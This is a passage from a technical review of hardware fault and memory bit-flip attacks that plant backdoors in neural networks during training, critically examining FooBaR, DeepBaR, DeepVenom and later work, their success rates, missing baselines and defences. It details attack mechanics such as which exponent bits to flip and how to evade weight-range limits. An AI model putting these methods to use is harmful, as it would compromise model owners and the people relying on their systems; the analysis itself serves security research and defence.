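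An attacker may not need the weights. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random noise, repeatedly mutated the images and kept those that a normal MNIST classifier scored highest. Within 200 rounds, the classifier's median confidence was 99.99% for images that looked nothing like digits. The method worked for every digit from 0 to 9.

FooBaR's loose tolerance may allow an even simpler image. A faint 7, with strokes at 0.7 on a background of 0.3, is within the permitted distance of every icon, and a benign network might well classify it as a 7.

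A success rate of 60% to 100% is therefore unremarkable in itself. The backdoor's advantage is that the attacker needs to know less about the trained network. Fischetti and Jo needed every weight, and their solver slowed down quickly as networks grew. With 70 hidden neurons, it proved its answer optimal within five minutes in only two thirds of cases, although an attacker would be content with any image that works, which is easier to find. Nguyen and colleagues had to query the network repeatedly. FooBaR's attacker needs no queries and only a small part of the weights.

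This saving probably would not justify the trouble of faulting a training run. An attacker who can recover the weights of 12 neurons from a device's emissions can probably recover the rest the same way, given more time. The backdoor would be more useful to an attacker who can obtain only the first layer's weights or has only one chance to submit an image.

### How stealthy the attack is

Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues (2023) describe FooBaR as "proven to be effective and stealthy" in *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training*. They count an attack as stealthy if the corrupted model's metrics stay close to a clean model's. The evidence that FooBaR is stealthy in this sense is good, at least for MNIST, but an attack that leaves accuracy normal can still be conspicuous in other ways.

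Blocking black images would not stop an attacker. In the fully connected network, 128 or fewer conditions on 784 pixels usually have far too many solutions for a victim to list. A victim could instead filter out anything that doesn't look like a handwritten digit, including the icons. The altered 4 would be more likely to pass such a filter, but the main success rates don't cover images of that kind.

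A person looking at the images would also notice noise, which gets worse as more neurons are faulted. *DeepBaR*, co-written by three of FooBaR's four authors, lists this visible difference from the original images as one of FooBaR's disadvantages.

Simulated faults leave no traces on a machine, so FooBaR also could not test whether an operator would notice the interference during training.

### A test for infected networks

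Breier and colleagues propose a check for networks trained on a machine that the owner does not trust. The owner computes fooling images just as an attacker would and feeds them to the network. If the network gives a large share of them the same label with high confidence, the owner should assume that someone injected faults during training, and retrain. Computing the 12 images takes less than an hour on a laptop. This requires much less computation than running the training two or three times to catch faults, which the researchers consider potentially impractical for AI on small devices.

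They suggest taking the threshold for the share from the least successful attacks and the threshold for confidence from the benign control. The confidence threshold is a problem because it comes from the column with the impossible values. This matters most when the owner silences a whole layer, because a benign network then also gives every image the same label, and only confidence distinguishes it from an infected one.

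The owner doesn't know which neurons the attacker chose, either. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick 12 neurons out of 128. Checking the first 12 would work in the simulation only because the simulated faults hit those neurons. Silencing the whole layer would cover every possible group, and the owner can do it without a fooling image by setting the layer's activations to zero in software. A probability far above 10% for one digit would be a warning sign. It is unclear how reliably this would reveal an attack on only 12 neurons, since the other 116 were never silenced along with them during training.

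Setting the activations directly would also help with convolutional networks, where the proposed test fails whenever the solver finds no image. This happened with three or more filters.

Breier and colleagues accept that retraining without faults removes the effect. This will work if the owner restarts from fresh weights on a trustworthy machine. Continuing from the infected weights is less certain to help, because clean images rarely make all the faulted neurons output zero at once.

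### Replications and later criticism

The experiments are small enough for others to repeat, and *Code from the IEEE TDSC 2022 paper* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2022) provides a notebook for each of the two networks. But no independent replication seems to have appeared. The follow-up work comes largely from researchers connected to FooBaR. Hou, who co-wrote FooBaR, supervised Bucko's thesis, *Fault attacks on training phase of deep neural networks* (2023), and both then worked on *DeepBaR*. Al-qudah and colleagues, who are outside this group, cite FooBaR's results without retesting them. The attack has apparently not been carried out physically in a laboratory either, since the 2026 overview of physical fault attacks on neural networks by Hommes and colleagues includes none on training.

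The main published criticism of FooBaR, in *DeepBaR*, is therefore close to self-criticism. *DeepBaR* argues that FooBaR's way of finding images cannot scale to the networks people use for photographs, because constraint solving is in general NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This overstates the difficulty for faults in the first layer, where the conditions are linear and the pixels can take any value in a range. Standard solvers handle even large problems of this type efficiently. The difficulty in FooBaR's convolutional network was probably that the conditions contradicted one another, which a faster solver would not change.

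The criticism is fair for deeper layers. Breier and colleagues injected faults into them during training and found that accuracy on ordinary digits held up, but they did not try to compute fooling images for those networks. FooBaR therefore demonstrates a usable backdoor only in the first layer of small networks trained on handwritten digits.

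## Simulation in ImageNet networks: the DeepBaR experiments

Breier and colleagues left large networks for future work because training them in a hand-written simulation would have taken too long. Most of the team returned to the problem in *DeepBaR*, which Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues posted in July 2024. They again simulated the faults in software, as in *FooBaR*, but attacked three widely used networks for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

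### Searching for an image by gradient descent

In place of FooBaR's solver, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues used gradient descent on the image. The search runs a copy x′ of an ordinary picture x through the infected network as far as the faulted layer and adjusts the pixels to reduce

loss = Σ H(aᵢ) + 1 − SSIM(x′, x).

The sum covers every activation aᵢ in the faulted layer. H is the Huber loss, which equals a²/2 for activations below 0.5 and 0.5a − 0.125 for larger ones. An activation of 3 adds 1.375 to the loss, instead of the 4.5 that a²/2 would give, so a few very strong activations don't dominate the search. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures in small windows and equals 1 if they are identical.

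The search ends when the network's confidence, presumably in the target class, exceeds 10%, or after 200 steps. In a ResNet-50 with a faulted deep layer, the attack succeeded on 70.4% of images with the Huber loss and 70.1% with a plain squared loss. Only the sum of absolute values did much worse, at 36.4%.

The similarity term has little influence for most of the search. VGG-19's last convolutional layer produces 100,352 activations per image. If just 1% of them equal 0.5, they add about 125 to the loss, whereas the similarity term cannot exceed 2. The pictures probably stay recognisable mainly because the search takes small steps and stops early. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues describe the noise as mostly imperceptible, but they show only example pictures and give no similarity scores.

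### The networks and the simulated faults

The three networks differ in how their layers connect. VGG-19 is a plain stack of 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so information can bypass the block. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues downloaded VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the same data. They trained VGG-19 for one epoch and the other two for either one or ten. Each run targeted one class, either great grey owl, goose or French bulldog. During training, they zeroed the outputs of all the ReLUs in one layer for a random 90% of the target-class images. In VGG-19 and ResNet-50, they randomly picked an early, a middle and a deep layer and faulted each in a separate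 run. In DenseNet-121, they faulted only the final ReLU layer. The experiments produced 33 infected networks.

The DeepBaR experiments kept the original task and last layer. Most fine-tuning uses a new last layer, which might learn the association faster because it has no earlier training to overwrite, but the experiments don't test this.

The paper also describes the attack as efficient because one epoch of faults can be enough. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so one epoch includes about 1,170 faulted images. To attack VGG-19's last convolutional layer, an attacker would have to force about 117 million ReLU outputs to zero. A simulation can't show whether anyone could do this to a real machine.

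### Success by depth

To test each infected network, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues altered about 3,000 photographs, three from each of the other 999 classes. They also altered 1,000 paintings to simulate an attacker who has no pictures like the training data. The table gives averages over the three target classes.

| Network | Epochs | Faulted layer | ASR, photographs | ASR counting only confidence above 10% | ASR, paintings |
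|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | early | 6.9% | 5.6% | 37.4% |
| VGG-19 | 1 | middle | 46.0% | 37.1% | 60.4% |
| VGG-19 | 1 | deep | 98.3% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | early | 7.2% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | middle | 46.4% | 44.8% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | deep | 70.4% | 46.5% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | early | 13.9% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | middle | 77.9% | 75.5% | 85.5% |
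| ResNet-50 | 10 | deep | 97.9% | 90.7% | 97.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | deep | 3.8% | 0% | 3.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | deep | 88.9% | 0% | 93.9% |

The attack succeeds more often at deeper layers in both networks where the researchers varied the depth. There are two possible reasons, and the results don't distinguish between them. The network may learn the association less well when the faults hit an early layer, because a blank signal must pass through many more layers to reach the output. Or the network may learn it well, but the search may fail to find an image that silences an early layer. In VGG-19, the search would have to silence 3.2 million activations in the first layer, 32 times as many as in the last convolutional layer.

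Setting the faulted layer's activations to zero in software would show whether the image search caused the failure. If the network then chose the target class, the search would be the cause. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues do not report such a test.

The DeepBaR paper concludes that the attack works about equally well on photographs and paintings, but this is true only of the most successful attacks. Faulting an early layer of VGG-19 succeeded more than five times as often on paintings as on photographs, while faulting a deep layer of ResNet-50 for one epoch had a success rate 12 percentage points lower on paintings.

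### Why DenseNet-121 was never confident

After ten epochs, DenseNet-121 assigned 88.9% of the altered photographs to the target class, but never with more than 10% confidence. The theory of a blank last layer explains this well. Only an averaging step separates DenseNet-121's final ReLU layer from the output layer, so a faulted image changes just the output biases.

These biases could not move far. The learning rate was 0.001, and each step averaged the gradients of 64 images. Momentum carried 90% of each update into the next, which multiplied its total effect by ten. One faulted image therefore raised the target's bias by at most 0.001 × 10 / 64, or about 0.00016. With 1,170 faulted images per epoch, the bias could rise by at most 0.18 in one epoch and 1.8 in ten.

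If all 1,000 biases started out equal, a lead of 1.8 would give the target class a probability of 0.6% on a blank signal and each other class 0.1%. The target would rank first, but reaching 10% confidence would take a lead of 4.7. After one epoch the target's probability would be only 0.12%, so small differences between the original biases could easily put another class ahead, which fits the success rate of 3.8%.

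Martínez-Mejía and colleagues explain the weaker results on the two deeper networks differently. They suggest that DenseNet's connections make it more resistant to forgetting, and that many ReLUs in very deep networks may already be dead (they output zero for every input). Neither is necessary to explain the low confidence in DenseNet-121. If the bias calculation is right, a higher learning rate or a longer attack would raise the confidence.

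ResNet-50 trained at the same learning rate, yet 90.7% of the altered photographs exceeded 10% confidence after ten epochs. Its deep layer was probably further from the output, which would have let the weights in between also learn from the faulted images. The same could happen in VGG-19, which has three fully connected layers after its last convolution.

The researchers chose the 10% threshold on the grounds that a victim would be suspicious of an answer with very low confidence. By that standard the attack on DenseNet-121 failed completely, but the paper's introduction lists 88.94% among its high success rates. Even 10% is lenient, since the network could give the other classes a combined probability of almost 90%.

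### Accuracy on ordinary images

| Network | Downloaded version | After one epoch with faults | After ten epochs with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.38% | 72.33% | – |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 74.47% | 75.18% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43% | 73.46% | 74.47% |

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues call the effect on training imperceptible. That is fair for VGG-19, but ResNet-50 lost 1.66 points of accuracy after one epoch, or about 830 more errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An owner who compared the network with the downloaded version would probably notice the drop.

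The faults may not have caused the drop in accuracy, however. Each class has only 50 validation images, so errors on the target class account for at most 50 of the 830. Ten epochs also contain ten times as many faults as one, yet both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were more accurate after ten epochs. This suggests that restarting the training reduced the networks' accuracy and that further training restored some of it. A network fine-tuned in the same way without faults would have shown how much the attack itself reduced accuracy, but the paper compares the infected networks only with the downloaded ones.

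Overall accuracy also can't rule out damage to the target class, since a network that misclassified every goose would lose only 0.1 percentage points. *DeepBaR* doesn't report accuracy for individual classes.

### The missing baseline

*DeepBaR* defines a check that would help show what the faults contributed. An attack "has successful validation" if the infected network assigns the altered image to the target class while the benign network still gives it the original image's label. The paper refers to four metrics but lists only three, and none of its tables reports how many attacks passed this check. The version of 30 July 2024 seems to be the latest.

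Even without the check, the results are good evidence that the faults planted an association. The loss contains no term for the target class, so the search doesn't favour owls or geese. A benign network would give each final image from the same search one label, so the success rates for the three target classes would add up to at most 100% and average at most 33%. Stopping the search as soon as the target appears could raise the average slightly, but not to the 98% for VGG-19's deep layer. The early-layer results, between 7% and 14% on photographs, are low enough that a benign network might match them.

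The association may not help the attacker. The attack assumes access to the infected network's weights and code, and, as with FooBaR, an attacker who has the weights could also fool a network without a backdoor. The method is almost the same, except that the loss directly rewards the target label instead of inactivity in one layer.

In the paper's own comparison, the ordinary attack succeeds more often than DeepBaR on all three networks. A method from *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is listed at 99.33% on VGG-19 and 99.16% on each of the other two, while DeepBaR's best results are 98.30%, 97.94% and 88.94%. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), several methods succeed on 100% of images when the attacker has the weights of a benign ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. That figure seems to count any wrong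 label as a success, which is easier to produce than a chosen one.

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues argue that their attack has other advantages. It needs no training data and no surrogate model (a stand-in that the attacker trains to imitate the victim's network), and it takes 200 steps, while the method of Wang and colleagues takes more than 1,000. But that method solves a harder problem, finding images that also fool networks whose weights the attacker doesn't have. An attacker who has the weights needs no surrogate and can start from a single picture, whether or not the network has a backdoor. The step count is also not unusually low. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of attacks meant to transfer between networks, allows 300 steps for targeted attacks.

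The backdoor could be more useful if the attacker knows only part of the network. Owners who fine-tune a public network often freeze the early layers and train only the last few. If the faulted layer and everything before it were frozen, the attacker could compute a fooling image from the public weights, without stealing anything from the finished network. In an ordinary targeted attack, the attacker would have to guess how the newly trained layers respond. This case may be the best argument for the backdoor attack, but the experiments don't cover it.

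### The comparison with DeepVenom

*DeepBaR* also claims higher success rates than DeepVenom, which flips bits of the weights in memory during fine-tuning. The paper gives DeepVenom's rates as 97.40% on a VGG network and 97.00% on a ResNet, which match the figures Cai and colleagues report for the attacker's own practice networks. For the victims' networks, Cai and colleagues report 98.8% on VGG-16 and 99.8% on ResNet-50, both higher than DeepBaR's results for similar networks.

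The correct figures don't show that DeepVenom is the better attack, because the tasks differ. DeepVenom's VGG-16 victim classified traffic signs and its ResNet-50 victim classified satellite images, and both tasks have far fewer classes than ImageNet.

DeepVenom's attacker also never sees the victim's weights, prepares a trigger on local copies of the public network, and can put the same patch on any image. DeepBaR's attacker has the finished weights and runs a new search for each image, but the changes are much harder to see than DeepVenom's patch, which covers nearly a tenth of the image. The paper reports 200 model queries for DeepBaR and thousands for DeepVenom, but this difference matters little here because both attackers can run the queries on their own computers.

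Unlike DeepBaR, DeepVenom includes a baseline in which Cai and colleagues tested their trigger on networks without bit flips. On VGG-16, the trigger succeeded for 18% of images without the flips and 98.8% with them, so the flips account for about 81 percentage points.

Several of *DeepBaR*'s other claims conflict with its own results:

| Claim in the text | Reported result |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 reaches 82.25% success after ten epochs | 97.94% with a deep layer faulted |
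| The infected VGG-19 has an accuracy of 73.329% | 72.33% |
| Accuracy falls by up to 0.8% on average | a fall of 1.66 points for ResNet-50 after one epoch |
| Success is higher than for targeted adversarial techniques | lower on all three networks |
| The attack needs 50 times fewer queries than other backdoor attacks | at least 5 times fewer, according to the discussion section |
| Retraining cuts success to about 5% on every architecture | one experiment, on VGG-19 |

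The 73.329% is probably a typo, since it would mean the attack improved VGG-19 by almost a point. The two figures for ResNet-50 are harder to reconcile. The comparison with other attacks also uses 97.94%, so 82.25% may be left over from an earlier draft.

### The retraining experiment

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues tested one defence, adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered images correctly. They used training photographs to compute 1,000 fooling images for a VGG-19 infected with great grey owl as the target class. They then fine-tuned the network on these images and 34,745 ordinary ones. Afterwards, only 5.33% of about 3,000 fooling images made from test photographs succeeded.

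This doesn't show that the fooling images helped. They made up less than 3% of the retraining data, and the ordinary images may have caused the whole drop in success rate. Any further training changes the weights, and an image tuned to silence a layer under the old weights may no longer silence it under the new ones. A control would be to train a second copy of the infected VGG-19 for the same number of steps on clean images only. If the attack's success rate on that copy also fell to about 5%, the adversarial part of the training would be unnecessary.

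The test should also let the attacker respond to the retraining. The description suggests that the researchers computed the test images before retraining and reused them afterwards. An attacker who obtained the new weights could repeat the search, and if the network still associated a blank layer with owls, the new images might work as well as the old ones did before retraining.

The researchers also knew which layer they had faulted. An owner who only suspects an attack would have to compute fooling images for every ReLU layer, and VGG-19 has 18 of them.

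## Memory bit flips during training: one simulation and one attack on real machines

FooBaR and DeepBaR both plant a backdoor by forcing activations to zero. A bit flip in memory can instead make a number much too large, and a network can learn from that too. In 2022, Cai, Zhang and Yao simulated such flips in the feature maps of image classifiers. In 2024, they and Chowdhuryy published DeepVenom, which flips bits of the weights on real computers.

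### Which bit to flip

The value of a 32-bit floating-point number with sign bit s, exponent E and mantissa M (the bits for its digits) is

(−1)ˢ × 1.M × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷.

The number 0.09375, for example, equals 1.5 × 2⁻⁴. Its exponent E is therefore 123, or 01111011 in binary, and its mantissa is a 1 followed by zeros. Flipping a single bit has very different effects depending on the position:

| Bit flipped | New value | Change |
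|---|---|---|
| Last mantissa bit | 0.0937500075 | less than one part in ten million |
| Second mantissa bit | 0.109375 | up by a sixth |
| Sign bit | −0.09375 | opposite sign |
| Eighth (last) exponent bit | 0.046875 | halved |
| Sixth exponent bit | 1.5 | 16 times as large |
| First exponent bit | 3.2 × 10³⁷ | 2¹²⁸ times as large |

Flipping a mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its value. Cai, Zhang and Yao report that activations in common image networks mostly lie between −1 and 1, so they judged that flipping a sign or mantissa bit would change too little to affect the network. Flipping the first exponent bit gives a number so large that training breaks down, so they chose the sixth exponent bit.

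They don't say which end they counted from. Counting from the left, as in the table, is more plausible, because the sixth bit from the right is already 1 in every number between a billionth and 2. Even counting from the left, the flip enlarges only some activations. Numbers between 1/8 and 2 already have a 1 in that position, and zeros, which ReLU often produces, stay practically zero.

### Simulated flips in feature maps

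Cai, Zhang and Yao took five networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned three on CIFAR-10 and two on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In each batch of 64 images, they chose one image from the target class and flipped one bit in each channel of its feature map at an early layer. A channel is the part of a feature map that one filter produces.

An activation in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so an attacker may be able to reproduce the fault's effect later by drawing something in that patch. After training, the attacker searches a square of 22 × 22 pixels, about 1% of the image, for a trigger pattern. The attacker tries each pixel in black and in white, keeps whichever makes the model more confident in the target class, and goes over the square three times, which takes about 2,900 queries to the trained model. Unlike the searches in FooBaR and DeepBaR,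 this one doesn't require the model's weights.

On average, the triggers succeeded on 99.98% of images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.60 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came from SqueezeNet, by far the smallest network, which lost 2.8 points. The other four networks stayed within 0.2 points of their normal accuracy.

The same search on a network trained without faults found patterns that worked on fewer than 25% of images. This comparison is needed because the search directly rewards patterns that produce the target label.

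On VGG16, Cai, Zhang and Yao also varied the share of batches they faulted from 100% down to 5%, and reported that the network still learned the backdoor at 10%. At that rate, the faults hit about 1.6% of the target-class images in each epoch, while FooBaR faulted half of them and DeepBaR 90%. A network may learn a backdoor more easily from an exaggerated value than from a layer that outputs zeros, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

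Real memory rarely has dozens of weak cells at the same position in different pages. The researchers therefore also spread the flips over up to 64 positions, and the success rate hardly changed.

The number of flips is a bigger obstacle. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten epochs is about 7,800 batches. With 64 channels per feature map, as in VGG16, the main attack needs about 500,000 flips, and attacking only a tenth of the batches still takes 50,000. At a fifth of a second per flip, roughly the rate in DeepVenom's tests, 500,000 flips would take more than a day. Each flip would also have to land while the right image's activations were in memory, an assumption built into the simulation.

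### Choosing flips for weights the attacker cannot see

DeepVenom avoids these problems by attacking the weights, which stay in memory and affect the model's output for every image. The attacker doesn't need to know which image the machine is processing. The attack is still difficult because the weights keep changing and the attacker can't read them.

The attacker knows the starting point because the victim is fine-tuning a public model. In the attack by Cai and colleagues, the attacker therefore downloads the same model, fine-tunes local copies for the same task and uses them to choose which bits to flip. The flips work on the victim's model only if the bits have the expected values there and flipping them has the same effect on the output.

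Exponent bits meet the first condition because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. A weight of 0.02 keeps the same exponent as long as it stays between 1/64 and 1/32, while its mantissa bits change with almost every update. Cai and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed about half of the mantissa bits. They restricted the attack to the last three exponent bits, where a flip from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2, 4 or 16. Nearly all the flips they chose on the local copies could then be applied to the victim's weights.

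The second condition is harder to meet because the victim replaces the model's last layer with a new one that starts from random weights. But the attacker can predict what that layer will learn. If some neurons just before it respond strongly to stop signs and weakly to everything else, their activity will raise the stop-sign score in any well-trained last layer. The attacker finds such neurons for the target class and designs a patch that activates them. The flips then make these neurons respond more strongly to the patch.

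The attacker chooses a flip by estimating how much it would change the loss. If a flip changes a weight by Δw and the loss has gradient g with respect to that weight, the loss changes by roughly g × Δw. One part of the loss falls as the patch activates the chosen neurons more strongly, and the other rises if the network makes mistakes on ordinary images, so the best flips strengthen the backdoor without reducing normal accuracy. The estimate is rough for large changes, so the attacker also tries the most promising flips on the local copies before choosing one.

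Fine-tuning the same model twice gives slightly different results, and a flip that works on one copy may fail on another. Cai and colleagues used five local copies and kept only flips that were possible on all of them. This raised the success rate on victims' models by 12% on average compared with using a single copy.

Attacks designed for finished networks did much worse. Cai and colleagues adapted two of them, TBT and ProFlip, and applied their flips at the end of the victim's fine-tuning, when no further training could undo them. Only 51% to 60% of the chosen bits could be flipped. On a vision transformer, an image network built from the same kind of layers as language models, TBT's success rate fell from 93.0% on the attacker's copy to 2.2% on the victim's.

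### Results on real machines

Cai and colleagues tested the attack on two Intel desktop computers, one with DDR3 memory and one with the newer DDR4. More than 99% of the attempted flips succeeded. Neither processor supports error-correcting memory, which is standard in cloud servers.

The table shows average success rates over ten fine-tuning runs per task. The "trigger alone" column gives the results for the same patch on victims' models without bit flips.

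| Network | Task | Flips | Trigger alone | Trigger and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | traffic signs (GTSRB) | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% |
| ResNet18 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% |
| ResNet18 | house numbers (SVHN) | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | satellite images (EuroSat) | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% |
| Vision transformer | photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% |

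The attack succeeded on an average of 97.8% of images with 11 to 49 bit flips, and it changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point.

The patch alone fooled the models on about half the images in three of the five tasks, so the flips account for only part of the reported success rate. They added 62 percentage points on average, and the most for the vision transformer and VGG16. On the attacker's own copies of VGG16, the patch alone had a success rate of 38.0%, higher than on the victims' models, and adding the flips raised the rate to 97.4%.

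All the physical attacks hit networks being fine-tuned on a CPU, with their weights in ordinary main memory. Cai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs little enough computation to run on CPUs, but most of it runs on GPUs. They repeated two of the attacks on an NVIDIA A40 by changing weight bits in software, and the success rates differed from the CPU results by less than 1.4%. This suggests the same flips would work in GPU training if an attacker could cause them, which the experiment didn't test. Researchers have since flipped bits in the memory of some graphics cards.

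The reviewers who accepted the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised the CPU limitation too. They also doubted that a real attacker could easily share a machine with the victim, obtain part of the dataset and track training progress.

### Forgetting and repeated rounds

Fine-tuning on clean data does not reinforce a backdoor. When Cai and colleagues flipped only the first group of bits, the backdoor's success rate rose immediately but then declined as training continued, ending at 51.5% on VGG16 and 36.5% on ResNet50.

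Training probably doesn't erase the backdoor by restoring the flipped weights, at least not the ones that changed most. At each step, Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which was 0.00002 here. Over the roughly 2,000 steps VGG16 had left, that adds up to about 0.04, too little to reverse a flip that raised a weight from 0.06 to 0.96. But the network has 138 million weights, and small changes in many of the others can weaken the flip's influence.

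DeepVenom counters this by flipping more bits as training continues. Every 100 steps, the attacker checks whether the backdoor still works on the local copies. If the success rate has fallen below 97%, the attacker adjusts the patch and chooses more flips, which also go into the schedule for the victim's machine. The first round uses the most flips, up to 20, and later rounds often use only one or two. The intervals between rounds tend to grow as the backdoor stabilises.

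The adjusted patch may account for some of the improvement. On ResNet50, the final patch fooled 58.6% of images without any flips, more than the 36.5% that remained after a single round of flips. Cai and colleagues could have separated the two effects by testing the final patch on a network that had received only the first round of flips.

The backdoor was fairly durable after the last round. When Cai and colleagues trained two of the victims' models for 50% longer, its success rate fell by at most 1.3%.

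### Where the attack is weak

The attack succeeded less often when the victim used a higher learning rate. With Adam, the average success rate was 98.7% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 85.5% at 0.00005. This fits the explanation above, because larger steps let the other weights adapt faster.

The weakest result was 58.0%, for ResNet18 on house numbers when the victim used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001. The patch alone reached 53.5% under the default settings, so the flips may have contributed almost nothing by the end. Cai and colleagues note that this attack had only three rounds, which left the network a long time to forget.

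The attacker also needs some of the victim's data, or very similar data. The main experiments assumed the attacker had 5% of the training set, and 3% worked nearly as well. With 1%, or 500 images of CIFAR-10, the success rate on ResNet18 fell to 47.8%, about what the patch alone achieved in the main experiment. On the vision transformer, the success rate averaged 40.2% with a standard deviation of 37 points, so the attack apparently worked well in some runs and failed in others.

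Precise timing mattered much less. On VGG16, starting the attack at any point in the first 90% of fine-tuning changed its success by less than 2%.

### Keeping weights within their normal range

Multiplying a weight by 16 often makes it larger than any other weight in its layer. Cai and colleagues tested a simple defence based on this, in which the training program records the largest and smallest weight in each layer of the public model and resets any weight that passes one of these limits to that limit. If a layer's weights originally ranged from −0.3 to 0.3 and a flip raised one to 0.96, the program would lower it to 0.3.

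This reduced the average success rate on two networks to 39.7%, but the results differed widely between them. The rate on VGG16 fell to 17.7%, almost exactly what the patch achieves alone, so the defence removed the whole effect of the flips. The rate on ResNet18 fell only to 61.7%, 15 percentage points above the patch alone.

An attacker who knows about the limit can apply it to the local copies too and choose flips that still work within it. Each flip then does less, so the attack needs more of them. VGG16 took 52 flips instead of 19 and ResNet18 took 46 instead of 15, and success rates recovered to just over 90%. The defence therefore makes the attack need about three times as many flips but doesn't stop it. Cai and colleagues did not report how the limit affects normal training, which may sometimes benefit from moving a weight outside its original range.

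### Later attacks on training

Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *WBP* (2024), removed the need to know the victim's task. The attacker has only the public model and 256 ImageNet images, and chooses bit flips that push the network's internal representation of any image with the patch as far as possible from normal. The attacker can make the label wrong but can't choose it. Across 24 combinations of network and task, the attack worked on 99.3% of images with an average of 26 flips. It still worked on an average of 97.5% of images in four networks trained for ten times as long as usual.

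These rates aren't directly comparable with DeepVenom's, because any mistake counts as a success here. The main results also don't include the patch alone, so they don't show how much the flips contributed.

*WBP* tests another defence, which protects the 1,000 weights most useful to an attacker, for example with error-correcting software. The attack's success rate fell to 3.9% on ResNet18 and 1.8% on DenseNet121, but by only about 30% on VGG16 and EfficientNet. The test assumes the owner can identify these weights.

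Vuillod, Hector and colleagues (2026), in *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips*, extended the method to federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. They simulated an attacker who can flip bits on one client's machine. Averaging reduces the effect of each flip. If five clients take part in a round and a flip raises one client's copy of a weight from 0.06 to 0.96 while the other four stay at 0.06, the average is only 0.24.

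The attack therefore flips another bit of the same weight each time that client takes part. In this example, if the other clients' copies of the weight barely change during training, the average goes from 0.24 to 0.38, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.88, which is close to the intended value after five flips. On ResNet-18, the full attack took 165 flips over 19 rounds and reached a success rate of 94%. The backdoor was still highly effective on that network more than 1,000 rounds later.

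Vuillod and colleagues also count any wrong answer as a success, which can be misleading. In one of their experiments, with 100 clients, the success rate was already 80% at the start because the model had barely learned the task and got most images wrong.

Vuillod and colleagues recommend using the highest learning rate that suits the task, since the attack became unstable or failed at a rate of 0.01. Limiting the overall size of the weights a client can submit also blocked the attack if the limit was tight enough. An adapted version of the attack got around most limits but needed about four times as many flips, several of them in the same weight in one round. They consider that unrealistic with Rowhammer.

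An attacker might not need to run a program on the machine. In *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025), Yuan, Hao and colleagues propose disturbing what the clients' cameras or microphones pick up, so that their updates keep changing the same few parts of the server's model. The server then accesses the same memory so often that nearby bits could flip. About 70% of the updates in their experiments were repeats. The attack is meant to disrupt training, and it offers no obvious way to choose the particular bits a backdoor requires.

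Sabotaging a network is easier than planting a backdoor in it because the attacker doesn't have to preserve normal accuracy. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) simulated up to four flips per epoch while fine-tuning six image networks for 50 epochs. The flips landed at random within a small group of high-precision values, such as the biases. Four networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 and ResNet50 partly recovered between flips, but their average accuracy still dropped from about 95% to 16% and 25%, respectively. Training can evidently remove a backdoor that depends on a few weights and still fail to repair much cruder damage.

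### Language models

No published attack seems to have planted a backdoor in a language model by flipping bits during training. Vuillod and colleagues list language models as future work. The recent bit-flip attacks on language models target them after training. *TFL* (2026) flips bits of pre-trained weights to change particular answers, and *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) explicitly assumes that training is over and the weights are fixed. The four language models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked were also already trained.

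Recent attacks on image networks have mostly targeted finished models. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used Rowhammer on a real machine to backdoor models running on a graphics processor that shares the computer's main memory, with an average success rate of 88.9%. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) needed only one flip to backdoor a finished network. An attacker who knows the final weights doesn't have to predict them or worry that further training will undo the change, although the backdoor disappears when the owner reloads the model.

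Language model training is also harder to attack because developers commonly compute with 16-bit weights but apply updates to a more precise 32-bit copy. The program overwrites the 16-bit weights from that copy after each step, so a flip in them would last for one step at most and affect later weights only slightly, through the gradients. To make a lasting change like DeepVenom's, the attacker would have to flip bits in the 32-bit copy, which large training runs often split across many processors.

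## Laboratory tests: can the required faults be injected into a machine that is training?

DeepVenom flipped bits in real computers, but FooBaR and DeepBaR only simulated their faults. The latter two rely on the 2018 DeepLaser experiment for evidence that an attacker could force a ReLU's output to zero on real hardware, but the small microcontroller in that experiment was running a network, not training one. Nobody seems to have published a physical attack of this kind on training since then.

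### The laser experiment

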